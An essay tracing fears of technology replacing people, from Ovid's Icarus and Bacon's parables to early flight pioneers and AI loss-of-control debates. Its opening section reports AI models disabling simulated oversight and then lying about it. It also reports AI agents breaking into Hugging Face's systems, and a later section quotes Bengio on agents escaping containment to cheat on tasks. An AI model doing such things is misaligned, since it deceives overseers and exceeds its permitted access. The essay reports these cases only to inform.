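# Fears that technology will replace humanity, from Icarus to artificial intelligence

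## What people mean when they fear being replaced by technology

People have long worried about what the things they make might do to them. This worry appears in the Greek myth of Icarus, who falls from the sky on wings his father built, in the machine-breaking of the English Luddites, in the robot films of the twentieth century, and in present-day arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that can do what normally takes human intelligence. People usually call what they fear "replacement", but they use the word loosely. A weaver who has lost his trade to a power loom and an engineer who cannot shut a system down may both use it, though they fear different things.

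People who fear being replaced by technology may mean at least three things: that people will lose their work to it, that they will lose control of it, or that it will destroy them and perhaps take their place. In his lecture *A Tale of Frankenstein*, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2024) makes nearly the same division, between the effects of machines on jobs, on freedom and on our survival as a species.

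### Work, control and existence

The fear of losing work is the easiest to pin down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts of research published before December 2025, cites a study of one online labour platform. Four months after the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022, writing jobs on the platform had dropped by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. The harm came from customers' choices rather than any fault in the chatbot, which did what its users asked at low cost. Such losses may not last, because cheaper work can also create demand. Another study in the review found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24% after ChatGPT's release. Economists call it technological unemployment when machines take jobs and new ones do not appear fast enough.

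Researchers can use payroll and wage records to check whether the feared job losses have already happened. Those who studied Denmark and the United States as a whole found no discernible link between AI and total employment, but others found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The fear of losing control appears in a 1951 lecture by the mathematician Alan Turing, quoted in Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020). Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control." The cause of this fear is different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three separate conditions for losing control: the machine must be able to escape direction, it must have some tendency to do so, and people must have put it somewhere that gives it the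 chance.

Until recently the evidence came mostly from laboratories, where researchers told AI models to reach a goal "at all costs" and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about having done so. In September 2026 a panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly reported that all three conditions had come together outside the laboratory, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer depend on being able to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, under which regaining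 control must be extremely costly or impossible. A breakout lasting an afternoon could therefore count as loss of control under the UN panel's definition but not under the other, and some disagreements over whether control has "already" failed probably stem from this difference.

People who fear being replaced may also mean that humanity will be wiped out. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) supplied both the word "robot" and the standard plot, in which robots turn on their creators and destroy them. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018), a short history of imagined and real automata, calls this story of rebellion the most potent of all AI fears. Destruction on that scale might follow from a loss of control, but people could also inflict it on one another with machines that obey perfectly. There are no past human extinctions to study, so the argument has to rely on theory, modelling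 and extrapolation from smaller failures.

Both camps know that no catastrophe has happened yet, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes speakers for whom the absence of a past catastrophe breeds complacency, and others who stress that a failure would allow no second attempt. It also includes the retort that believers in AI doom, when asked for a mechanism, make one up without evidence. The lack of a catastrophe so far cannot settle the dispute, because both sides would expect it.

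The three fears can overlap. If a society hands enough of its decisions to AI systems, people may lose control of events without any machine having resisted them, and the fear for work gradually becomes the fear for control. Still, people seem able to tell the fears apart. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), a study of 330 Americans, reduced employment came up 144 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times, as separate worries. The distinction also matters when reading history. If employment recovered after some earlier wave of machinery, that is good news about work, but it has no direct bearing on whether anyone could switch off a machine that had begun to act on its own.

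### Promising too soon and using too soon

Fear of a technology often grows alongside excessive confidence in it. That confidence is *ahead of capability* when people promise a technology before it can do what they claim, and *ahead of control* when people use it before anyone can keep it safe.

Enthusiasm for a technology can run ahead of what the technology can do, or ahead of people's ability to control it. Progress alone tends to cure the first problem and may well aggravate the second. Suppose a manufacturer advertises a car that does 200 kilometres an hour, but it only reaches 90 and has excellent brakes. The buyers have been misled, but they are as safe as anyone else on the road, and a better engine would solve the problem. If a rival's car really does reach 200 but has brakes designed for 90, it is dangerous, and a better engine would make it more dangerous.

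AI offers examples of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, and commercial pressure to put speed before risk management. On the second problem, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, called the distance between technical advances and effective safeguards "a critical challenge" in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

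Exaggerated expectations can undermine later research and investment, according to *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, whereas misplaced trust has already exposed people to manipulation and violations of their privacy. The two problems sometimes overlap. An inflated claim about automatic braking, for example, can lead to a failure of control, because a driver who believes it will brake late.

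### Four hopes, each with its fear

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) is the best-known attempt to classify what people imagine about thinking machines. It surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works and groups its findings into four pairs, each a hope and its corresponding fear.

*Immortality* is the hope that AI will transform medicine and let people live much longer, or for ever. The matching fear is *inhumanity*, that people who extend their lives may become more machine than human and lose the identity they wanted to preserve. *Ease* is the hope of freedom from drudgery, and the matching fear is *obsolescence*, being left without work or purpose. *Gratification* is the hope of enjoying the free time, including with a machine that is a perfect friend. The matching fear is *alienation*, that people will come to prefer machines to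 each other. *Dominance* is the hope of power over others, for instance through smarter weapons, and the matching fear is *uprising*, that the AI will turn against the people who hold that power.

Cave and Dihal hold that control mediates between the two halves of each pair. It could explain the difference between ease and obsolescence. A machine that does the washing and one that does a clerk's job both save labour, but the householder chose to hand over the washing, while the clerk had no say. The role of control is clearer with dominance and uprising, where the weapon is the same and the only difference is whether people still control it. Film scripts also fit this idea. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI.

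In *The automaton chronicles*, Cave and Dihal trace the fragility of human control over machines to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". A perfect servant or soldier needs a mind of its own to do the job well, but that mind would also let it refuse orders. This is a persuasive explanation for the fear of an uprising, but it explains less about the fear of obsolescence, because a machine can replace a whole office of workers without having a mind of its own.

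Cave and colleagues later showed the eight ideas to 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, one at a time and in random order. If hope and fear are two views of the same prospect, people who know one should tend to know the other, and the hopes should make them uneasy.

| Hope / fear | Had heard of the hope | Had heard of the fear | Excited by the hope | Concerned by the hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality / inhumanity | 19% | 13% | 25% | 21% |
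| Ease / obsolescence | 53% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| Gratification / alienation | 16% | 20% | 11% | 30% |
| Dominance / uprising | 30% | 44% | 17% | 34% |

Strikingly, nearly three times as many people felt concern as felt excitement about gratification, which the survey described as a perfect friend, always there to listen. Cave and colleagues infer that respondents saw the darker scenario behind the cheerful wording. They may be right, though a general dislike of AI would produce much the same numbers, and the gap between 30% and 44% in the last row is not small. Cave and colleagues also acknowledge that their wording of obsolescence overlapped with alienation, because it mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs.

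The scheme and the three kinds of replacement do not match exactly. Obsolescence is the fear of being replaced at work, and uprising covers both control and existence. Inhumanity is a sort of succession in which nobody dies but people become something other than human. Alienation hardly fits any of the three kinds, unless a friend whose company nobody wants any more counts as replaced.

Cave and Dihal chose the 300 works themselves, so the collection can show that a fear exists and what form it takes, but not how common the fear is or that there are exactly four pairs. Works in which intelligent machines are moderately useful presumably had little chance of becoming famous. The portrayals were also Anglophone and Western. Cave and colleagues note that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend, so a scheme based on stories from there might not have paired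 gratification with alienation.

### Stories, forecasts, warnings and evidence

The history of these fears mixes myths, novels, forecasts and warnings, and people tend to cite them all together. A myth has no known author and no date by which it must come true. It lasts because people keep finding it worth telling, sometimes with a new moral. A novelist or playwright may be serious about the future but also has to hold an audience.

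In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to using fiction as evidence about the future. He borrowed one point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that hardly anyone makes films in which humankind suddenly dies out, with no warning and no successor, because they would be no fun to watch, though this may be much more probable than human heroes winning a war against robots. Yudkowsky's own objection was that a storyteller has to choose a single future and fill in every detail. Nobody can write a scene in which the hero carries a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%, and the author can never simply answer "I don't know." Yudkowsky also noticed that people who do not believe *The Terminator* still treat it as a precedent, and when someone mentions a very clever AI, they ask whether that didn't lead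 to nuclear war.

Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics have similarly spread beyond the fiction he invented them for. A 100-page report by the US Navy refers to them, even though, as Kanta Dihal remarks in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, there would have been no story if they had worked perfectly.

Stories are still useful. The Royal Society credits them with bringing alternative futures to the surface so that people can debate them, and if a play contains an argument, readers can test it like any other. Stories are also good evidence about the people who told them. *R.U.R.* proves that a writer in 1920 could imagine manufactured workers wiping out their makers, but neither the play nor its later retellings can establish how likely that is to happen.

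A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it is most useful when it includes a date or a probability, because then it can be tested. Turing's remark that machines would "not take long" to overtake people is a forecast, but it is hard to test because it includes neither. Wilks (2019), in a lecture on the dangers of AI, quotes a more elaborate forecast by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers call such a system a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition makes his fairly optimistic forecast a warning as well.

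A warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts, so it is hard to judge afterwards whether it was right. If people take precautions, the harm never arrives and the person who gave the warning looks foolish. An unfulfilled warning should therefore be called a false alarm only if the technology turns out to have been incapable of the harm. The opposite is a missed warning, which was correct and early but which people failed to act on in time.

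Evidence is different from a warning, even when both come from the same person in the same week. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks, and he called for immediate action. Two days earlier, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which he co-chairs, had released its assessment of the Hugging Face breach. The assessment separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. It makes no prediction of a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. What the agents did is evidence, but it supports the warning in Bengio's speech only as far as one can reason from that breach to worse ones.

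### Where the cases come from

Most cases in any history of this subject are chosen because they are famous. *AI Narratives* (2020), a collection edited by Cave, Dihal and Dillon, runs from Homer through a medieval legend about the android of Albertus Magnus to cyberpunk, and other accounts cover much the same material. The cases below are also the ones people already argue from, plus early flight and the forecasts of AI researchers, where we can compare what enthusiasts promised with what happened. The list is not a fair sample of past fears, because spectacular failures stay famous while worries that came to nothing tend to be forgotten.

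The list is also mostly Western. Hollywood dominates how the English-speaking world, and much of the rest, pictures intelligent machines, and *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2024) tried to correct the balance with 25 chapters arranged by region. Leaving out other regions can change the story. Western Europe lost the craft of building automata for the better part of a thousand years, while Byzantine and Islamic engineers kept it going. Around 850, the Banu Musa brothers, in what is now Iraq, published a *Book of Ingenious Devices* that included a water-powered organ. Western Europeans came to regard such machines as foreign and somewhat suspect. Their legends reflect that suspicion but contain much less about what the engineers themselves hoped for or feared.

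## The story of Daedalus and Icarus and its changing moral

Most people now encounter Icarus through the phrase "flying too close to the sun", which describes someone who wants too much and suffers for it. One of the longest ancient versions of the story, by the Roman poet Ovid in book 8 of his *Metamorphoses*, contains much more than that, and later writers have drawn opposite lessons about knowledge and technology from it, depending on which parts they kept.

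### Ovid's story

Daedalus is an architect and craftsman on Crete, where Minos is king. In Brookes More's verse translation of Ovid's *Metamorphoses* (1922), he builds the Labyrinth, a maze in which Minos hides the Minotaur, a monster half man and half bull. The maze is so confusing that Daedalus himself can hardly find the way out. Before the flying episode, he has come to hate Crete and longs for home, but Minos will not let him go.

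A. S. Kline's prose translation of the episode, *Ovid's Icarus*, opens with Daedalus realizing that Minos can block the land and the sea but "does not rule the heavens". He turns to what More calls "arts unknown", and in Kline's version he "altered the natural order of things". To make the wings, he lays out feathers from the shortest to the longest, like the reeds of pan pipes, ties them in the middle with thread, fixes them at the base with beeswax and bends them into a gentle curve. His son Icarus stands beside him, catching at bits of down and softening the wax with his thumb, unaware that he is playing with something dangerous.

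Daedalus tests the wings himself first, hovering in the air. He then tells his son Icarus to keep to a middle course, because moisture will weigh the wings down if he flies too low and the sun will scorch them if he flies too high. He also tells Icarus to follow him and not to head for the Great Bear or Orion. Daedalus weeps and his hands tremble as he fits the wings on the boy's shoulders.

The wings carry them into the air. Ovid imagines that a fisherman, a shepherd or a ploughman might have looked up and taken them for gods. They have passed Delos and Paros, with Samos on their left, when Icarus starts to enjoy himself, stops following Daedalus and climbs. The wax softens and the feathers come away. He beats the air with bare arms and falls into the sea, calling for his father. Daedalus shouts for him, sees feathers on the waves and curses his inventions. He buries the body on the island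 now called Icaria.

Ovid continues the story past the point where most retellings stop. A partridge watches Icarus's burial from an oak and whistles with pleasure. The bird was once Perdix, Daedalus's nephew and apprentice, who made the first saw by copying a fish's backbone in iron and then invented a pair of compasses. Daedalus could not bear a rival, so he threw the boy off Minerva's temple and claimed he had fallen by accident. The goddess caught Perdix and turned him into a partridge, a bird that still avoids heights. Daedalus reaches Sicily safely, and King Cocalus takes him in.

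### What the short version leaves out

Daedalus warns Icarus about both the sun and the sea, but the popular phrase "flying too close to the sun" preserves only the first warning. A more nervous boy, warned only about the sun, might well have flown too close to the waves and drowned. The business writer Seth Godin based *The Icarus Deception* (2012) on the forgotten warning, arguing that flying too low is the worse mistake because it feels safe.

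The wings work within the limits Daedalus sets, and he survives by keeping to them. Enthusiasm in this story gets ahead of control rather than capability, because Daedalus cannot control how his son Icarus flies. He knows how the wings will fail and warns Icarus, but with few other ways off the island, he still puts them on a child who has never flown. The warning goes unheeded, and it is an odd one because it comes from the man who built the wings.

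In Ovid, the fear of replacement appears in the Perdix episode, where Daedalus sees his pupil becoming better than he is and tries to kill him. His rival is another human being. Perdix's saw and compasses are good tools, and Daedalus objects that somebody else thought of them. In the story of Icarus, the wings take nobody's job and have no will of their own.

Hubris is the Greek word for the arrogance of people who forget their place, especially before the gods. Whether Icarus is guilty of it depends partly on the translator. More's Icarus is "foolish", "proud of his success" and "bold in vanity". Kline's Icarus begins "to delight in his daring flight" and climbs because he is "drawn by desire for the heavens". Kline is closer to Ovid's Latin, which uses the verb *gaudere*, to rejoice, and doesn't mention vanity. Ovid describes a boy enjoying himself, who disobeys his father but challenges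 nobody. No god punishes him, and he falls because the wax in his wings melts.

### A jealous god, and a boat

A version that does fit the word hubris survives in ancient notes on the plays of Euripides. There Icarus thinks himself greater than Helios, the sun god, and Helios turns his rays on him. Icarus is punished for insulting a god, and the wings hardly matter to the story.

Other ancient writers did not believe in the wings and looked for an ordinary event behind the story. In their accounts, Pasiphaë, the wife of Minos, gave Daedalus a boat, and he invented the first sails to outrun the king's galleys. Icarus fell overboard on the way to Sicily and drowned, and Heracles built a tomb for him. As in Ovid's version, the new device works, the father survives and the son dies. But these accounts leave out the sun, and with it any hint that the two had strayed somewhere human beings do not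 belong, which makes it hard to draw a moral from Icarus's death.

Some tellings end with Daedalus, after his son's death, hanging up his wings in a temple of Apollo and promising never to fly again. This is the closest the tradition comes to an inventor giving up a technology for good.

### Prying into the heavens

In the sixteenth century Icarus became a warning to people who wanted to know too much. The Italian jurist Andrea Alciati put him in an emblem, a page combining a motto, a picture and a short verse. In Alciati's *On Astrologers* Icarus falls from the sky into the sea, and the theological library at Emory University reads the verse as advice to astrologers to make their predictions with great care. A modern note on the 1542 Paris edition of Alciati's *Emblemata* gives a harsher reading, in which predicting the future from the stars is itself hubris, and those who try will fall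 as Icarus did for coming too near to God's realm. In both readings, the physical danger of flight is replaced by the astrologer's risk of being wrong in public or impious.

In *High and Low* (1976), an article on forbidden knowledge in the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, the historian Carlo Ginzburg suggested that high and low were for many centuries one of the basic oppositions in human life. "High" things included the stars and God's intentions as well as anything physically high, which helps explain how a story about altitude could become one about curiosity.

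The Dutch emblem writer Florens van Schoonhoven gave an extreme form of the warning in *Emblemata* (1618). He paired Icarus with Phaethon, another rash son in Greek myth who reached too high and fell from the heavens. In his Latin commentary, he wrote that anyone who wants to touch the heavenly fires will melt with Icarus. He added that in such matters the only praiseworthy boldness is to dare nothing, and the only knowledge is to know nothing.

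Van Schoonhoven wrote his emblem with his countrymen's dispute over predestination and free will in mind. Without that context, it sounds hostile to learning. He complained that the dispute had set province against province and citizen against citizen, and that preachers who should have been making peace were inflaming it while an enemy stood almost at the gates. He feared civil war. The emblem is sensible as advice to stop fighting over questions that nobody can settle, but it would be poor advice to an engineer, who can test whether a design works.

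Ovid's text gives the emblem writers a little support. Icarus feels a "desire for the heavens", and Daedalus forbids him to aim for the constellations. But that order is about navigation. Daedalus wants the boy to follow him instead of steering for the stars. And if travelling through the sky were itself the offence, Daedalus should have drowned too, since the idea was his.

Painters could change the moral by what they left out. *Landscape with the Fall of Icarus*, which survives in two copies of a lost work by Pieter Bruegel, includes Ovid's ploughman, shepherd and fisherman, but none of them marvels at the boy. The ploughman looks down, the fisherman fishes, and only Icarus's legs show above the water near the corner. Art in Society's *Bruegel's Icarus and the Perils of Flight* collects rival explanations. W. H. Auden, in a poem of 1938, saw a world that turns away from suffering, in which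 the ploughman may have heard the cry but "it was not an important failure". Others hold that Bruegel's contemporaries would have sided with the ploughman, because he does honest work that will get him to heaven and has no reason to stop for the victim of somebody else's folly.

Daedalus appears in only one of the two copies of Bruegel's *Landscape with the Fall of Icarus*, a difference that matters for the history of technology. In that copy, the shepherd looks up at him as he flies. In the other, much more famous copy, the shepherd stares at an empty sky, so anyone who knows the story only from that picture sees no evidence that the wings worked.

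### Bacon's two chapters

In *Of the Wisdom of the Ancients*, Francis Bacon (1561–1626), an English philosopher and statesman who promoted experimental science, treats the Greek myths as parables and gives Daedalus and Icarus a chapter each. In the chapter on Daedalus, the more original of the two, he makes Daedalus stand for mechanical skill and calls him "a man of the greatest genius but of very bad character".

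Bacon uses Daedalus's inventions to argue that the mechanical arts "serve as well for the cure as for the hurt" and can mostly undo the harm they cause. Daedalus built the device that allowed Pasiphaë to mate with a bull, and she gave birth to the Minotaur. He built the Labyrinth to hide the Minotaur, then revealed how a person could use a thread to get out. Bacon writes that human life owes a great deal to the mechanical arts in religion, government and culture generally, but that they also produced poisons and guns, which have been more destructive than the Minotaur.

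Bacon describes the two uses of technology very well, but the story gives less support to his comforting idea that the arts can undo their own harm. When Ovid mentions the thread, he names Ariadne, the daughter of Minos, and gives Daedalus no credit for it, so Bacon must have been following another tradition. In any version, the remedy comes late, since the Minotaur had been eating Athenians for years before Theseus killed it.

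Bacon also doubted that governments could do much about dangerous inventions. He thought it foolish to punish a craftsman with banishment, because a skilled man is welcome anywhere and foreigners often value him more than his neighbours do. In the parable, Minos stands for the law, which forbids certain arts that people still practise in secret. Bacon thought such arts usually die out because they fail to do what they promise, and so fall from esteem like Icarus from the sky. Studer (1998), in *Francis Bacon on the Political Dangers of Scientific Progress*, takes the chapter as proof that this great promoter of science was never naive about how people would use it, and that he rejected many of the controls people still propose.

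Studer is right that Bacon is sceptical of law, but Bacon offers little to put in its place. He relies on disappointment, which only curbs enthusiasm for things that don't work as promised. Of the examples he mentions, it will deal with fortune-tellers, because their customers eventually notice the failures, but not with guns, which do what the gunsmith promises. Icarus is also an awkward emblem for this remedy, because the wings in Ovid's story work exactly as described.

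In *Bacon's Essays, and Wisdom of the Ancients*, the chapter on Icarus begins as a conventional lesson in moderation. Bacon repeats both of Daedalus's warnings, that heat will melt the wax and damp will loosen it, and says that virtue runs straight between excess and defect. But if a man must die of one or the other, Bacon thinks "Icarus chose the better of the two". He considers excess a fault of the young that has something noble about it, like a bird that "claims kindred with the heavens", and compares defect to a reptile crawling on the ground.

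While van Schoonhoven was telling his readers to dare nothing, his contemporary Bacon found something to admire in Icarus, who dared too much. Bacon kept some of the older caution, but he applied it to theology rather than invention. In his chapter on Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for humankind, he blames people's slow progress on their belief that they already know enough, but he also condemns those who try to subject divine wisdom to human reason.

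Bacon thought flying too high was a better failure than flying too low because it does a person more credit, but nothing in Ovid suggests this. Bacon's judgement may be fair when the only person at risk is the one who chose the height. It is much harder to defend when other people are at risk too. His habit of treating father and son as separate lessons lasted, and in the 1920s J. B. S. Haldane and Bertrand Russell wrote opposing essays on science, Haldane's named after Daedalus and Russell's after Icarus.

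### Wings, sun and artificial intelligence

The physicist Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heads the Future of Life Institute, ended a speech in Lisbon on 12 November 2024 with the myth. "Don't get hubris like Icarus," he told the audience, according to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI*. In his version, the wings stand for "tool AI", systems that people build for particular problems, such as curing diseases or preventing accidents, and that stay under human control. The sun stands for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that is smarter than people and can do virtually any task.

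Tegmark uses the image of Icarus to argue that people can have most of what they want from AI without building AGI. He called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", and said there was no evidence that anyone could control it. When critics say that useful and dangerous kinds of AI cannot be separated, he points to biotechnology, where safety rules restrain human cloning and people still get vaccines. Nextgov reports that he also proposed a way to make AI tools safe. A powerful AI that nobody trusts would write the tool, together with a mathematical proof that the tool meets a specification set by humans. People would then only have to verify the proof, which is far easier than finding it.

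In one respect this is closer to Ovid than the popular phrase is, because Tegmark wants to keep the technology that the wings stand for. But the sun existed before Daedalus built anything, whereas AGI will exist only if somebody makes it. The danger is also different, since Icarus dies when his wings fail, while Tegmark fears machines that work so well that they "will take control" and make people irrelevant, which has no parallel in Ovid.

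The myth may even be too weak an analogy for Tegmark's case. Icarus's mistake kills only him, and his careful father reaches Sicily. If an AI system escaped human control altogether, the people who had advised against building it would be in as much danger as everyone else.

Ralph Losey, who writes a blog on law and technology, had objected to the comparison the year before, when Tegmark used it in a TED talk. *Plato and Young Icarus Were Right* (Losey, 2023) calls the myth "ancient propaganda to maintain control and preserve the status quo" and says it was meant to frighten children into obedience. In Losey's new ending, Daedalus encourages his son, and Icarus reaches the sun, acquires superintelligence and flies home. Losey takes the idea from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which a prisoner gets out and sees the sun, and he compares the old myth to the shadows on the cave wall that the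 prisoners mistake for reality.

Losey also has practical reasons. The environment is failing, and he believes that people cannot repair it with the tools they have. He also argues that nobody can stop AI development, because every army is afraid of falling behind. He sees AI as a tool, not a creature, so he thinks we should fear the people who use it. He accepts some regulation but opposes deliberately slowing development.

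Ovid's version does not support the charge that the myth is propaganda. His Daedalus is a fugitive who gets past a king's blockade with a machine nobody has seen before, and he "urged the boy to follow". A ruler who wanted contented subjects would hardly spread this story. It works better as a lesson in obedience, since Icarus ignores his father and dies. But when Daedalus sees the feathers on the water, he curses his own inventions rather than his son.

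Plato also gives Losey's argument doubtful support. His dialogue *Meno* borrows from the legend of Daedalus, although Losey says Plato rejected the old myths, including this one. In the legend, the craftsman's statues were so lifelike that they wandered off unless their owner tied them down, and a statue that wandered off was not worth much. Socrates compares them to true opinions, which also slip away until a person understands why they are true. Still, the image of a wonderful device that is worth little unless its owner can hold on to it would suit Tegmark's argument rather well. In Plato's allegory of the cave, the freed prisoner looks at the sun last, once his eyes have adjusted.

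Losey never explains what holds the feathers on in his new ending. A better argument for flying higher, which he does not make, is that Daedalus's warning depended on the wax, so an inventor with a stronger glue could reasonably have ignored it. Calling Icarus brave does not help answer whether anyone has an equivalent safeguard for AI, which is a technical question.

Losey does revive Daedalus's warning against flying too close to the sea, though he doesn't mention it. He argues that AI is urgent because delay can also kill people, through problems that better AI might have solved in time. Tegmark could reply that tool AI will solve them. Together the two men cover both halves of Daedalus's warning, but they disagree about whether there is a middle way, with AI powerful enough to solve these problems and still weak enough to control. Daedalus had an easier job because he had made the wings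 himself, knew what the sun would do to the wax, and could fly ahead to show his son the right height.

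## Attempts at human flight before 1903

In the eleventh century Eilmer, a monk at Malmesbury Abbey in England, believed the story of Daedalus was true and tried to fly like him. According to the chronicler William of Malmesbury, he fixed wings to his hands and feet, jumped from a tower and flew more than a stade, roughly 200 yards, before a bad landing crippled him for life.

Eilmer mistakenly believed the myth of Daedalus, but he was right that a person could fly. Others kept trying for some nine centuries before anyone managed powered flight, and several of them died in the attempt. Their history shows the harm that premature enthusiasm can do when the goal is possible.

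### Eilmer's missing tail

William wrote in about 1125 and belonged to the same abbey, so he could have heard the story from monks who had known Eilmer as an old man. The history blogger Beach Combing, in *Flight in Eleventh-Century England* (2011), distrusts most tales of this kind but finds the evidence for this one "frighteningly good". William also reports that Eilmer blamed the crash on forgetting to give himself a tail.

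The date is less certain. Historians, including Lynn White in a 1961 study, have usually put the flight between 1000 and 1010. They rely on William's report that when Eilmer saw the comet of 1066, he said he had last seen it long ago. They take the earlier sighting to be Halley's comet in 989. *When did a medieval monk first try to fly* (2026) describes a challenge to this dating by James Aitcheson of the University of Leicester, who points out that another bright comet appeared in 1018. If Eilmer was remembering that one, he may have flown as late as the early 1040s.

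John Lienhard of the University of Houston, who draws on White's study, thinks knowledge built up gradually through these early flights. Ibn Firnas, who glided at Córdoba in about 875, had no tail to land on, and Eilmer later discovered that a glider also needs a tail to stay steady. Lienhard suggests that returning crusaders may have brought Eilmer the news from Spain, but the First Crusade set out only in 1096, decades after Eilmer's flight. Eilmer would also presumably have fitted a tail if he had known in Malmesbury why Ibn Firnas needed one.

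The early attempts charted in the magazine Cabinet look more like repetition than progress. Around the date White gives for Eilmer's flight, a man named al-Djawhari put on wooden wings, jumped off a mosque and died. In 1162, a man in Constantinople planned to fly a furlong in a pleated white garment but fell immediately.

### Lilienthal's five hours

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, published a book on bird flight in 1889, and other builders relied on his tables of air pressure on curved wings. He built his first glider in 1891 and made more than 2,000 glides over the next five years, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Gliding Pioneer*.

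On 9 August 1896 Lilienthal crashed at Stölln, near Berlin, and he died the next day. In DW's *120 years ago* (2016), Andreas Dillman of the German Aerospace Center attributes the crash to unsuitable weather and probably a mistake by Lilienthal, rather than to a badly built glider. The audio guide *Lilienthal's Crash and Death* describes a mild, sunny day with a gentle wind. Even in such weather, sunshine can cause sudden gusts by heating the ground unevenly.

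Lilienthal's gravestone carries the words "Sacrifices must be made", as if he had accepted death as necessary for progress. Smithsonian Magazine traces the phrase to a book his brother Gustav and Gustav's wife, Anna, published in 1930. The director of the Otto Lilienthal Museum doubts that these were Lilienthal's last words, though he concedes that Lilienthal often said them.

Wilbur Wright, an American bicycle maker who took up flying with his brother Orville, estimated that Lilienthal's two thousand glides amounted to only about five hours in the air over five years, ten seconds at a time. In Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, he remarks that nobody would think it safe to cycle through a crowded city street after so little practice.

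### Langley's two launches

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, concentrated on power. In 1896 he flew unpiloted steam-driven models. No earlier powered model had stayed up for even half a minute. The US War Department gave him $25,000 in 1898 to build a version that could carry a man, and another $25,000 a year later. Langley had estimated that construction would cost $50,000, in a letter reproduced in *Manned Flight Attempts*. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight, Parts I and II* reports that the Army's money ran out nearly two years before the last launch, and that the Smithsonian paid for the rest.

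Some of this money bought a remarkable engine, which weighed 120 pounds and produced more than 50 horsepower. On 7 October 1903 a catapult on a houseboat launched the full-size machine, the Aerodrome, over the Potomac with Langley's assistant Charles Manly at the controls. It fell straight into the river. Manly at first told reporters that the balance was wrong. After workmen examined the wreck, he and Langley instead blamed a metal part that had caught on the launching car and pulled the nose down.

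They tried again on 8 December. By the time a tugboat had towed the houseboat into position, it was getting dark, the wind was gusting at up to 18 miles an hour, and blocks of ice were floating in the river. Manly thought the conditions "almost disastrous" for an experiment, but they had no money to wait until spring, so it was "now or never". The tail and rear wings collapsed during the launch. The machine reared up until it was vertical, then fell backwards into the water on top of Manly. His cork-lined jacket held him underneath until he ripped it in two. He swam clear and came up against a block of ice. A workman who dived in to rescue him was soon in danger too, because the houseboat was drifting towards them both.

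Langley and Manly again suspected the launch, but they never settled the cause. Smithsonian curator Peter Jakab offers another explanation in Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*. Langley had simply scaled up his models, but the loads on a flying machine grow much faster than its size. Manly insisted that the frame was strong, citing four men who had jumped up and down on it in the workshop. That test was weak evidence about the wings, and a newspaper photograph of the December launch shows broken ribs in three of the four. Major Macomb, the Army's observer, reported that the machine had very little margin of safety.

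Langley's public promises were fairly modest. In August 1903 he warned the press against "quite unfounded expectations" and said his earlier successes had come only after failures. But his enthusiasm outpaced his work on control. Even if the launch had gone perfectly, Manly would have had to learn to balance the Aerodrome on its first flight, with a 50-horsepower engine running.

### One to ten million years

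Two days after the October crash, and 69 days before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* published an editorial titled "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019) quotes its main argument, an analogy with evolution: if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to fly well, and a bird with no wings needed ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years.

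The writer probably meant the figure partly as mockery, but the reasoning is poor even as a joke. People can work toward a goal and record what they learn, which evolution cannot do, so it is hard to see why they should take at least a hundred times as long.

Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* defends half of the editorial. Langley's machine was a fiasco, and it flew, just barely, only after the aviator Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later. The editorial's mistake was to treat one man's failure as evidence about everyone's chances. *The Times* did much the same on 10 December, after the second crash, when it urged Langley to stop wasting his time and money on airships, as Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, in another publication, drew a more sensible conclusion from the October crash, that no scientist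 succeeds in every experiment and an untried flying machine is especially risky.

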